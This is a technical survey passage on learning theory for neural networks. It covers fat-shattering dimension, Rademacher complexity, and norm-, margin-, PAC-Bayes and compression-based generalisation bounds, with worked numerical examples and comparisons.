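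Aiyer and colleagues also apply their result to testing generative models, such as image generators. Suppose we measure a model's distance from the true distribution by taking each function in a class of test functions, comparing its average value under the two distributions, and using the largest difference. If fat(γ) is finite at every γ for this class, samples from the true distribution are enough to estimate that distance. If fat(γ) is infinite at some γ, a method can still choose between two models, but the chosen one may be up to three times as far from the true distribution as the other, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

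### The link to Rademacher complexity

A large fat-shattering dimension forces the Rademacher complexity to be large on some samples. Suppose a class γ-shatters all m points of a sample, with thresholds rᵢ. For any random signs σᵢ, some function is at least γ above the threshold wherever the sign is +1 and at least γ below it wherever the sign is −1. For this function,

(1/m)Σσᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ γ + (1/m)Σσᵢrᵢ.

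The last sum averages to zero over the random signs, so the Rademacher complexity is at least γ. So if the complexity is below γ on every sample of m points, fat(γ) is less than m. For linear functions, the Rademacher complexity is at most BR/√m, so fat(γ) is at most (BR/γ)², the same limit as before.

We can fill a sample larger than the shattered set by repeating each shattered point equally often. The random signs then partly cancel at each point, and the Rademacher complexity of this sample is at least γ√(fat(γ)/(2m)).

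Rademacher complexity is not, in general, bounded above by a constant times γ√(fat(γ)/m), although this is sometimes stated as a bound. One counterexample is the class of all functions whose only values are 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w. For this class, fat(γ) is zero at any γ above w, so the formula gives zero. But the Rademacher complexity is w on any sample of distinct points, because some function in the class matches every pattern of signs.

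A correct upper bound has to account for all the differences that one scale misses. With a single cover of N functions and radius r, and outputs between −1 and 1, the proof by Aiyer and colleagues gives at most r + √(2 ln(2N)/m). The term r allows for the error of approximation. Richard Dudley's chaining method improves on this by using many covers. It approximates each function coarsely and then adds smaller and smaller corrections from finer covers. Combined with a bound on covering numbers that Shahar Mendelson and Vershynin proved in 2003, it shows that the Rademacher complexity is at most

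C(α + (1/√m)∫ √(fat(cε) ln(2/ε)) dε),

where the integral runs over scales ε from α to 1, α can be any number between 0 and 1, and C and c are constants. These covers use the root-mean-square distance over the sample instead of the largest distance at any point, so their size need not grow with m.

How fast fat(ε) grows as ε shrinks determines which scales contribute most to the bound. If it grows more slowly than 1/ε², the integral stays finite down to ε = 0, and the Rademacher complexity falls like 1/√m. For linear functions, fat(ε) grows like 1/ε², which is the borderline case, and the integral adds only logarithmic factors. If fat(ε) grows like 1/ε^10, as it does for functions of ten inputs with a limited slope, fine scales contribute most, and the best choice of α gives a bound that falls like m^(−1/10), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound then requires about a thousand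 times as many examples.

Rademacher complexity also gives a margin bound directly, without covers or fat-shattering. Replace the count of margins below γ by a ramp that equals 1 for margins up to zero, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at γ. The ramp is never below the error and never above the count of small margins. Its slope is 1/γ, so applying it multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko developed bounds of this kind in 2002. In its usual form, for a fixed γ, the test error is at most the fraction of training margins below γ plus

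(2/γ) × (Rademacher complexity) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For the linear functions with γ = 0.1, this added term is 0.021 at a million examples, compared with 3.6 in Bartlett's theorem. Reducing the term to 0.18 takes about 14,000 examples here and a billion in Bartlett's theorem.

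## How large is the fat-shattering dimension of a neural network?

If its weights are small, a network of sigmoid units can have a small fat-shattering dimension no matter how many units it has. Bartlett's 1996 theorem limits the sum A of the absolute weights into any one unit, and it places no limit on the number of units. For a network with n inputs, each between −B and B, fat(γ) is at most of order

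- B²A⁶ log n/γ⁴ for two layers, and
- B²(cA)^(L(L+1)) log n/γ^(2L) for L layers.

Here "sigmoid" covers any fixed activation function with bounded outputs and a limited slope, and the constant c depends on that function.

Bartlett also proved a version that allows inputs and first-layer weights of any size. For two layers, this bound is of order A²n/γ², ignoring logarithms, so it grows in proportion to n, as the VC dimension of a linear rule does. The two grow alike because a sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights behaves much like a linear function of its inputs, and adding units to a linear network does not enlarge the set of functions it can compute. Leonid Gurvits and Pascal Koiran had earlier obtained a bound that grows like n² for two-layer networks with threshold units in the hidden layer.

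### Replacing a million units with a few thousand

The proof approximates a large network by a small one, using a lemma that Andrew Barron attributed to Bernard Maurey. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of hidden units whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to A. We draw hidden units at random, each with probability proportional to its absolute weight, give each drawn unit the sign of its weight, and multiply by A. If the output is 3f₁ − 2f₂, for example, then A = 5, and each draw gives 5f₁ with probability 3/5 and −5f₂ with probability 2/5. The average draw is therefore 3f₁ − 2f₂.

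The average of k independent draws has an expected squared error of at most A²/k, so at least one set of k draws has a squared error no larger than this. With A = 5, the average of 2,500 suitably chosen units therefore matches the network's output with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 over the sample. This holds whether the network has ten thousand hidden units or a million.

The approximation gives a small cover of the whole class. If N functions cover everything that one hidden unit can compute, each of the k places can hold one of these functions, its negative, or nothing, so there are at most (2N + 1)^k combinations. An accuracy of ε requires k of about A²/ε², so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about (A²/ε²) log N.

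The same lemma gives N, with the n inputs in place of hidden units. A hidden unit applies its activation function to a weighted sum of inputs, each of size at most B, so about (AB/ε₁)² draws approximate it to within ε₁. Each draw has 2n + 1 possible results, so log N is about (AB/ε₁)² log n. The output weights can multiply errors in the hidden units by up to A, so ε₁ must be about ε/A. This makes log N about (A⁴B²/ε²) log n, and multiplying it by A²/ε² gives A⁶B² log n/ε⁴.

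The last step turns this covering number into a bound on the fat-shattering dimension. If a class 4ε-shatters d points, it contains a function for each of the 2^d patterns, and functions whose patterns differ at many points are far apart on average. Bartlett uses an earlier result that any cover of radius ε then has at least 2^(d/32) members, so a small cover implies a small d.

For deeper networks, we repeat the sampling at each layer. Each step towards the inputs requires about A times finer accuracy, so the layers contribute factors of A², A⁴, …, A^(2L), whose product is A^(L(L+1)). Each layer also contributes a factor of 1/γ².

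### What depth costs

Doubling A multiplies the two-layer bound by 2⁶ = 64, so the margin bound then needs about 64 times as many examples to stay the same. The cost rises steeply with depth:

| Layers | Power of A | Power of 1/γ | Effect of doubling A | Effect of halving γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | × 64 | × 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | × 4,096 | × 64 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | × 1.1 billion | × 1,024 |
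| 10 | 110 | 20 | × 1.3 × 10³³ | × 1.0 million |

Anthony and Bartlett give a version with explicit constants. If all inputs and unit outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the activation function has a slope of at most 1, as the hyperbolic tangent does, then

fat(γ) ≤ 4(32/γ)^(2L) (2A)^(L(L+1)) ln(2n + 2).

They also prove a bound based on the number of weights W. For A = 2, it is 16W(L ln 2 + 2 ln(32W) + ln(1/γ)). The general bound depends only logarithmically on A and γ.

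With hyperbolic tangent units and no biases, the single-output version of LeNet-300-100 has 265,300 weights. For A = 2 and γ = 0.1, the bound based on the number of weights is about 154 million, and the bound based on their size is about 5 × 10²³. Both are far above the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The size-based bound is smaller only for networks with more than about 3 × 10²⁰ weights. A = 2 is already a severe limit for a unit with 784 inputs, since it allows an average absolute weight of at most about 0.0026.

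The true dimension may be much smaller than either figure. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that the fat-shattering dimension could explain how a flexible network generalises well if the network can fit noise only at small γ, but that the dimension is hard to compute for arbitrary networks. Bartlett's theorem gives an upper bound instead, but for deep networks this bound is too large to settle the question.

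### Small weights as an explanation

Bartlett offered the theorem as a plausible explanation for why networks often succeeded with far fewer training examples than weights. If trained networks have small weights and a small squared error on the training data, the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than their number. The 1996 paper does not measure the weights of any trained network.

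He also saw support for two common training methods: weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown much. The margin bound can be made to hold for all values of A at once, as it can for all γ. Choosing the network with the lowest bound then means minimising the sum of a training-error term and a penalty that grows with A.

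But weight decay usually penalises squared weights, which does not control A tightly. The squares of a thousand weights of 0.01 add up to only 0.1, while their absolute values add up to 10. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues without data augmentation, weight decay also changed CIFAR-10 test accuracy by only −0.1 to +1.3 percentage points. So if small weights explain why these networks generalise, ordinary training must keep the weights small even without weight decay.

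### ReLU networks and the rescaling problem

Zhang and colleagues object that Bartlett's bound does not apply to the ReLU networks they tested. The theorem requires an activation function with bounded outputs, and a ReLU's output has no upper limit. The sampling step needs bounded outputs because a few draws cannot represent a sum in which a rarely drawn unit may have a very large output.

Bounding the inputs answers this part of the objection. If the inputs have size at most B and the first-layer weight sums are at most A₁, a hidden ReLU unit outputs at most A₁B. If the output weights also have a sum of at most A₂, the same sampling argument still gives a two-layer bound of order (A₁A₂B/γ)⁴ log n.

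A more fundamental problem is that the size of the weights in a single ReLU layer is a poor guide to the function. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit that computes 2·max(0, 3x). Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives 0.2·max(0, 30x), which is the same function and so has the same margins and test error. But the largest weight sum has risen from 3 to 30, so a bound proportional to A⁶ would be a million times larger for the second network.

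The same change would alter the function a sigmoid network computes, because multiplying the input weight by ten makes the sigmoid steeper without making it taller. A useful measure for a ReLU network has to combine the layers so that the factors cancel. The product A₁A₂ does this, since it is 6 for both versions of the example. Later bounds based on spectral norms or on paths through the network also use products across layers.

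### Which limits on the weights are enough?

An upper bound can be large because of a weak proof, so lower bounds on the dimension are also useful. Anthony and Bartlett prove that learning requires many examples when the fat-shattering dimension is large. For each function in the class, consider the probability that its margin is below γ. An algorithm whose test error must be within ε of the lowest such probability needs at least on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale 2γ after clipping the functions' outputs to within 4γ of the decision threshold.

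This theorem assumes that adding a constant to any function in the class gives another function in the class, which is true when the output bias is unrestricted. Some such condition is necessary. For example, the class of all functions with outputs above 1 has infinite fat-shattering dimension, but there is nothing to learn because every function in it labels every input +1.

For average squared error, learning to within ε of the best function takes at least on the order of fat(4ε) examples. A general upper bound is of order fat(ε/256)/ε², ignoring logarithms. For two-layer networks with bounded weights and unlimited hidden units, Anthony and Bartlett describe an algorithm that needs only about fat(ε) examples, again ignoring logarithms. This class is convex, because a weighted average of two such networks is another network with more units and a weight sum still within the bound. Their proof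 uses this convexity, which a class with a fixed number of sigmoid hidden units lacks.

*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) compares limiting the spectral norm of the hidden layer's weight matrix with limiting its Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In both cases, the vector of output weights has length at most b, the inputs have length at most R, and the chosen norm is at most S.

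If only the spectral norm is bounded, the fat-shattering dimension of a ReLU network with H hidden units is at least of order (bSR)²H/γ², provided that there are enough inputs and this quantity is large enough. The dimension therefore grows with the width even when the norms stay fixed. If the Frobenius norm is bounded instead, about (bSR/γ)² examples are enough at any width, ignoring logarithms. This holds for any activation function that has a bounded slope and is zero at zero, though the order given here assumes a slope of at most 1.

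A random matrix shows why the spectral norm does not capture the effect of width. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with random entries of +0.01 and −0.01 has a spectral norm of only about 2, because the signs largely cancel for any input vector. Replacing every entry with its absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, removes this cancellation and raises the spectral norm to 100. The Frobenius norm is 100 in both cases.

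The lower bound needs an activation function with a sharp bend at zero, such as the ReLU. Vardi and colleagues prove that a spectral limit is enough for sufficiently smooth activation functions, including polynomials and some smoothed versions of the ReLU. It is also enough for certain convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to many patches of an image. Good upper bounds for a fixed number of inputs are still missing.

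Their paper also describes the shortcomings of earlier lower bounds. Those in Anthony and Bartlett's book depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, and don't isolate the effect of the norms. Amit Daniely and Elad Granot showed in 2019 that networks with n inputs, at most n hidden units and bounded spectral norms can shatter about n² points with a constant margin. But they allow inputs of length √n, so their result doesn't separate the effect of width from that of input length.

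These theorems show which quantities matter, but their constants are unspecified, so they do not give a number for a particular network. The Frobenius bound fits well with what is known about training. Vardi and colleagues cite proofs that gradient methods for ReLU networks with the usual classification losses are biased towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. When a two-layer network is rescaled to minimise this sum without changing its output, the sum equals twice the product of the two layers' norms, and the bound depends on this product.

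### When a good fit forces small weights

Norm bounds usually apply only after training, when the weights can be checked. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021), in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that for two-layer networks without negative output weights, a good fit to the training data guarantees in advance that the output weights are small. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any training method.

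For sigmoid units, the proof assumes that each hidden unit's weighted sum is distributed symmetrically around zero, so each unit receives a sum of zero or more on about half the examples. The proof then uses a weaker statement that holds for all possible hidden units at once, which is that each outputs at least 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, on at least a third of the examples. Since no output weight is negative, these contributions cannot cancel, and the network's average output is at least about 0.09 times the sum of its output weights. A network with a small training error can't have an average output far above the average label, so the sum must be small. With an average squared error of 0.01 and labels of average size 1, the sum is at most about 23.

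Gamarnik and colleagues then use Bartlett's fat-shattering bound to limit the squared error on new data. For sigmoid and threshold units, the number of examples required grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs n, provided the hidden weights of the sigmoid networks are not extremely large. For ReLU units it grows like n⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the ReLU's output is unbounded, they replace it with a version that levels off at 1, and shrink the hidden weights so that the two versions almost always agree.

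The constants make the guarantee useless in practice. It requires at least c·2²¹·A⁸n/α² examples, where c is an unspecified constant, A is the bound on the sum of the output weights, n is the number of inputs and α is the permitted increase in squared error. With A = 23.4 and α = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ × c examples per input.

The restriction to non-negative output weights also matters, because with negative weights we can add two identical hidden units with output weights of +1,000 and −1,000. They cancel, so the function stays the same while the weight sum grows by 2,000. Unlike the rescaling problem, this cancellation affects sigmoid networks too. In deeper networks, similar cancellations can happen between hidden layers, and Gamarnik and colleagues leave that case open.

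Their theorem also covers random labels, which no network can predict accurately on new data, so with enough examples, networks of this kind cannot fit random labels closely. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues did fit random labels, so the theorem describes a much less flexible kind of network.

### Results from 2026

The theorem of Kratsios and colleagues on standard feed-forward architectures covers the fat-shattering dimension as well as the VC dimension. It reverses Bartlett's assumptions: the size of the network is fixed, and the weights can be as large as they like. For a bounded loss, training and test averages are then within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

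C(K ln²(K/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where C is a universal constant and K depends on the architecture and the loss. The theorem proves that K is finite but gives no value for it, and K may grow without limit as the network grows. It therefore can't explain why a larger network should generalise as well as a smaller one.

Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, found upper and lower bounds on the fat-shattering dimension of a class of functions that sparse ReLU networks can compute. A formula builds these functions from the data without iterative training and keeps their slope at or below a chosen limit S. On an n-dimensional space, the fat-shattering dimension of the class at scale γ is of order (S/γ)^n.

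They also prove that no class with the same slope limit can have a dimension of lower order if it can approximate every bounded function within that limit to within γ. For S/γ = 10 and ten inputs, (S/γ)^n is ten billion. A class of such networks with a small fat-shattering dimension therefore cannot approximate some functions of limited slope. Whether that is a disadvantage depends on which functions occur in practice, and the theorem does not cover this.

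*Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses a sequential version of the dimension for learning from examples that arrive one at a time. This version replaces the fixed set of points with a tree, so each input can depend on the earlier above/below choices. At each branching, at least one of the two choices reduces the dimension of the remaining set of functions by at least 1, and the proof uses this to bound the total error.

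For transformers, unlimited context length raises the same problem as unlimited width. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) shows that the VC dimension can be infinite when the context can have any length, even if all weights lie between −1 and 1. The fat-shattering dimension at a fixed margin is also infinite if the output scale is unrestricted. Limits on the attention and output weights give a finite cover at every accuracy, and so a finite fat(γ) at every γ.

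Their guarantee for new data does not get worse with context length, but it assumes that the input vectors change gradually along the sequence. Furuya and colleagues found support for this assumption in physical time series, but word vectors in text behaved differently. The guarantee also improves very slowly with more data. With N training sequences of one-dimensional inputs and the target function's smoothness parameter set to 1, the error bound is proportional to the cube root of (log log N)/(log N). Increasing N from a million to a trillion reduces the bound by only about 14%.

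## How do later norm and margin bounds measure the complexity of deep networks?

Most later bounds keep Bartlett's 1996 idea of comparing the size of the weights with the margin, but they do not compute fat(γ). They bound the test error through Rademacher complexity, covering numbers or a method called PAC-Bayes. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the test error is at most

(fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + CR/(γ√m),

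where R limits the length of the inputs and C is a measure of the weights. When there are several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.

C takes the place in this formula of the weight vector's length in the linear case. If the Rademacher complexity of a class is at most CR/√m on every sample, then fat(γ) is at most (CR/γ)², by the same argument as for linear functions. The bounds differ mainly in how they calculate C. All the measures below multiply norms across layers or along paths to avoid the rescaling problem of ReLU networks.

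### Group norms and path norms

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked which limits on the weights control a ReLU network of any width. They studied group norms, which first combine the weights into each unit and then combine the units of a layer. One example is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, which Bartlett had used. Another is the Frobenius norm. With either norm, C is 2^(L−1) times the product of the layers' norms, and the width does not appear. (With the first norm, R is the largest input value instead of the input length, and the bound has a factor that grows like √(log n) with the number of inputs n.)

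Some other group norms cannot limit capacity. One example measures each layer by the length of the longest weight vector into any of its units. Replacing every hidden unit with H copies and dividing the outgoing weights by H leaves the function unchanged. The weight vectors into the copies keep their length, but those into the next layer become √H times shorter, so enough copies make the measure as small as we like. The sum of absolute weights into each unit does not change under this operation. The Frobenius norm rises by a factor of √H in one layer and falls by the same factor in the next, so the product of the two norms is unchanged.

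The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output, then adds up these products. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, whose input weights are 3 and 100 and whose output weights are 2 and 0. Its path norm is 3 × 2 + 100 × 0 = 6, because the second unit has no effect on the output. Multiplying the largest weight sums in each layer would give 100 × 2 = 200. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove a bound in which C is the path norm times 2^L, with the same logarithmic factor for the number of inputs.

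The powers of 2 come from a proof that removes one layer at a time. A layer matches random signs best when all its weight is on the single unit that correlates most strongly with them, so the bound does not depend on the width. But this correlation may be positive or negative, and allowing for both possibilities when removing the ReLU multiplies the bound by 2 for every hidden layer.

### Spectral norms

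Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply spectral norms instead. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far apart the network can move two inputs. If sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, their measure is

C = (s₁s₂…s_L) × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2).

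The quantity bᵢ measures how far the weights of layer i are from a reference matrix fixed before training. It is the sum, over all units in the layer, of the distance between the unit's incoming weights and the reference weights. The reference can be zero, but the identity matrix is a better choice for a residual network, whose layers add their input to their output. The bound holds for all margins and all weights at once, and does not depend explicitly on the number of classes.

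Its proof builds a cover of the possible weight matrices one layer at a time, using the same sampling lemma as Bartlett's 1996 proof. For an error of at most εᵢ in layer i, the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to bᵢ²/εᵢ². The later layers can multiply this error by at most the product of their spectral norms. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to make the whole cover as small as possible. Dudley's chaining then turns the covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

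The bound still depends on depth and width. When the reference matrices are zero, every bᵢ is at least sᵢ, so the second factor is at least L^(3/2) for a network of L layers. In a layer of H units, bᵢ can be as large as √H times the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix.

### The PAC-Bayes version

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a random choice of network. Before seeing the data, we fix a probability distribution P over networks. After training, we choose a second distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error under Q is at most the average training error under Q plus

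2√(2(KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. If P is Gaussian noise around zero and Q is the same noise around the trained weights, KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

A network that tolerates more noise therefore gets a better bound. Suppose the squared weights sum to 100, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. With σ = 0.1, KL is 5,000 and the added term is 0.90. If the network still works with σ = 1, KL is 50 and the added term is 0.10.

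Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, calculated how much noise a ReLU network can always tolerate. If the noise changes each layer by a matrix of spectral norm uᵢ, no larger than sᵢ/L, the output moves by at most

eR(s₁s₂…s_L)(u₁/s₁ + … + u_L/s_L).

As long as the output usually moves by less than γ/4, a bound for the noisy network yields one for the original network. The resulting measure, ignoring logarithms, is

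C = L√H × (s₁s₂…s_L) × √(F₁²/s₁² + … + F_L²/s_L²),

where Fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i.

The proof is simpler than the covering argument, but ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is never better than Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's. The two bounds match when all layers have the same norms and all units have weight vectors of the same length.

The ratio Fᵢ²/sᵢ² is the stable rank of a layer. It is 1 if the layer stretches vectors in only one direction, and H if it stretches all directions of an H-dimensional space equally. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro show that, even if the product of spectral norms is no larger than γ/R, their bound is tighter than a VC bound only when the stable rank is well below H/L. A large random matrix has a stable rank of about H/4, which is above the H/10 threshold for a ten-layer network, so the norm bound does not improve on the VC bound for such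 a network with random weights.

### Reducing the cost of depth

A very thin network shows that depth alone need not increase capacity. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, consider a single ReLU unit followed by any number of layers with one weight each. If the product of the layers' norms is at most M, one ReLU unit with a weight vector of length at most M can compute every function that this network can. A satisfactory bound should therefore depend on M but not on the number of layers.

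"Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks" first reduced the factor of 2^(L−1) in the Frobenius bound to √(2L ln 2) + 1. For ten layers, the factor falls from 512 to 4.7. The proof still removes one layer at a time, but it bounds the exponential of the correlation between the network's outputs and random signs, then takes the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L ln 2, and a suitable scale for the exponential reduces this to a term of order √L.

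A second version removes the dependence on depth entirely, provided that the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms. In a very deep network, some layer must then have a stable rank close to 1. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix changes the output little. The later layers then depend on a single number, so the network behaves like a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. However, this bound falls as m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2). *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) refines the first version so that it often has no explicit dependence on depth.

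All these results still contain the product of the norms. Golowich and colleagues prove that such a product is generally unavoidable for classes defined by limits on each layer's norm.

The following table compares the measures for a ten-layer network in which each layer is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with spectral norm 1. In one case the matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. In the other they have rank one, with weight vectors of equal length. The figures leave out logarithms and most constants. The bounds multiply each norm measure by R/(γ√m) and the VC figure by 1/√m.

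| Bound | Orthogonal layers | Rank-one layers |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 512 |
| Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 |
| Spectral norms, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| VC dimension, √(WL) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

No single norm bound is best for both rank-one and orthogonal layers. The Frobenius bounds work very well for rank-one layers but are far too large to be useful for orthogonal ones, where each Frobenius norm is about 32 and the product over ten layers is about 10¹⁵. For orthogonal layers, every norm bound is worse than the VC bound.

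### True and random labels at different margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used their measure to revisit the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues. They trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. To exclude other influences, they removed all normalisation and regularisation and used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 throughout.

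At the end of training, the margins on the two versions of the data had similar distributions. However, raw margins are not very informative because they depend on the scale of the weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) likewise points out that a margin bound without the norms would not be valid.

The informative quantity is the normalised margin. For each training example, they divided the margin by C and by a factor that accounts for the size of the inputs and of the sample. Apart from logarithms, this is the inverse of the added term in the bound, so a normalised margin of 2 corresponds to an added term of 1/2. After this division the two distributions separated clearly, and the margins for random labels were much smaller than those for true labels. (The plots use an earlier version of C, based on sums of absolute weights. Other versions gave almost the same results.)

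Comparisons with other data mostly followed the difficulty of the task:

- On MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, normalised margins were far larger than on CIFAR-10.
- With random labels, MNIST margins fell slightly below those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- CIFAR-100, which sorts images into 100 classes instead of ten, had margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

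Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky connect the CIFAR-100 result with the high test error they observed on that dataset. The result is still a weakness if the network classified new CIFAR-100 images better than chance, because a network trained on random labels cannot do that.

They also tracked the networks during training. The product of the spectral norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap, unlike the ordinary length of the weight vector, but it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing it by the margins removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised while the weights continued to increase. Weight decay did not visibly change the distribution, just as it had made little difference to test accuracy in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

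These results suggest an answer to the random-label puzzle. The same architecture can fit both true and random labels, but fitting random labels takes larger weights relative to the margins. Considering only networks with a large normalised margin may therefore exclude the fit to random labels while keeping the fit to the true ones. The fat-shattering dimension likewise depends on the margin with which a class of functions can fit labels.

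The answer is incomplete in two ways. First, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky do not prove that gradient descent finds networks with large normalised margins, and they list this as an open problem. Second, the theory rules out fitting random labels only at normalised margins above about 1, and trained networks can have far smaller margins. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) evaluated several norm bounds on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The spectral bound was the best of the earlier ones, but its value of C²R²/γ² was about 10¹⁵, even without the factors for depth and logarithms. With 50,000 training images, this makes the added term about 140,000. At such values, the theory is consistent with the observed difference between true and random labels but does not imply it.

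### Why products of norms are too pessimistic

If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 2, together they contribute a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to C. The correction for depth multiplies this by at least 10^(3/2), or about 32. If R and γ are both 1, the added term falls below 1 only with more than a billion training examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can overstate how much a network stretches its data, because each norm measures the direction that a layer stretches most, and the data may lie in other directions. Suppose each of ten layers has two units. The odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 1,024. But an input with two positive coordinates comes out unchanged, because the network doubles each coordinate five times and halves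 it five times. If the layers did stretch the data by a factor of 1,024, the margins could increase by the same factor and cancel it.

We cannot fix this by multiplying the matrices first and taking the norm of the result, because the ReLUs between the layers switch units on and off. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky note that a network can compute a nonzero function even if the product of its weight matrices is zero.

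Arora and colleagues instead measured how a trained network acts on its training data. They took the input to one layer of VGG-19, added random noise with a norm 10% of the input's, and tracked the resulting error through the later layers. The relative error shrank rapidly, whereas a bound based on spectral norms must allow for it to grow at every layer.

They describe this stability with several quantities, the most important being the layer cushion μᵢ. This is the smallest value, over the training examples, of the length of the layer's output divided by the product of the layer's Frobenius norm and the length of its input. A large cushion means that the layer passes on the data much more strongly than random noise. An orthogonal 1,000 × 1,000 layer has a cushion of only 0.03, while a rank-one layer has a cushion of 1 if the inputs all lie along the direction it stretches. The interlayer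 cushion is a similar quantity for several consecutive layers.

Stability leads to a bound because a stable network is compressible. The method fixes a set of random matrices with entries of ±1 before training. After training, it stores the overlap between a layer's weight matrix and each random matrix as a single number, then rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from these numbers. A few numbers are enough because the errors behave like random noise, which the later layers dampen. If the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its outputs stay within γ of the original network's on the m training examples, then the compressed network's test error is at most the fraction of training examples on which the original network's margin is at most γ, plus a term of order √(q log r/m).

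The resulting bound contains the largest output on the training data where earlier bounds have the product of norms. For VGG-19, the effective number of parameters was very small in the later layers but not in the earlier ones:

| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
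| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

These figures ignore constants, logarithms and the factor for depth. The bound is many orders of magnitude tighter than the earlier ones but still vacuous, because layer 6 alone has about 70 times as many effective parameters as there are training images.

Arora and colleagues also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, and the network trained on true labels had larger cushions. Their theorem covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework that extends the bounds to the original network.

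### Measuring the distance from the starting weights

Training begins with random weights, which can be large even though they contain no information about the data. A bound can avoid counting them as complexity by measuring how far the weights move from their initial values. The reference matrices of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky already allow this, but their measure of the distance can grow with the width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound for two-layer networks that does not depend on network size, but only for smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU.

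Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with distance from initialisation. For a two-layer network with one output, they multiply the distance each hidden unit's weight vector has moved by that unit's absolute output weight, then sum over the hidden units. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units with output weights of 0.01, and training moves only one hidden unit's weight vector, by a distance of 1. The new path norm is 0.01, while the product of the Frobenius norms of the output layer and of the change in the hidden layer, which several earlier bounds use, is 1.

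The bound has a second term for the random hidden units, because training can combine their outputs in many ways even if it leaves the units unchanged. This term does not grow with the width under a common method of choosing the starting weights. The bound otherwise depends on the width only through a logarithm, and it holds for any activation function with a limited slope. For ReLU networks, Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

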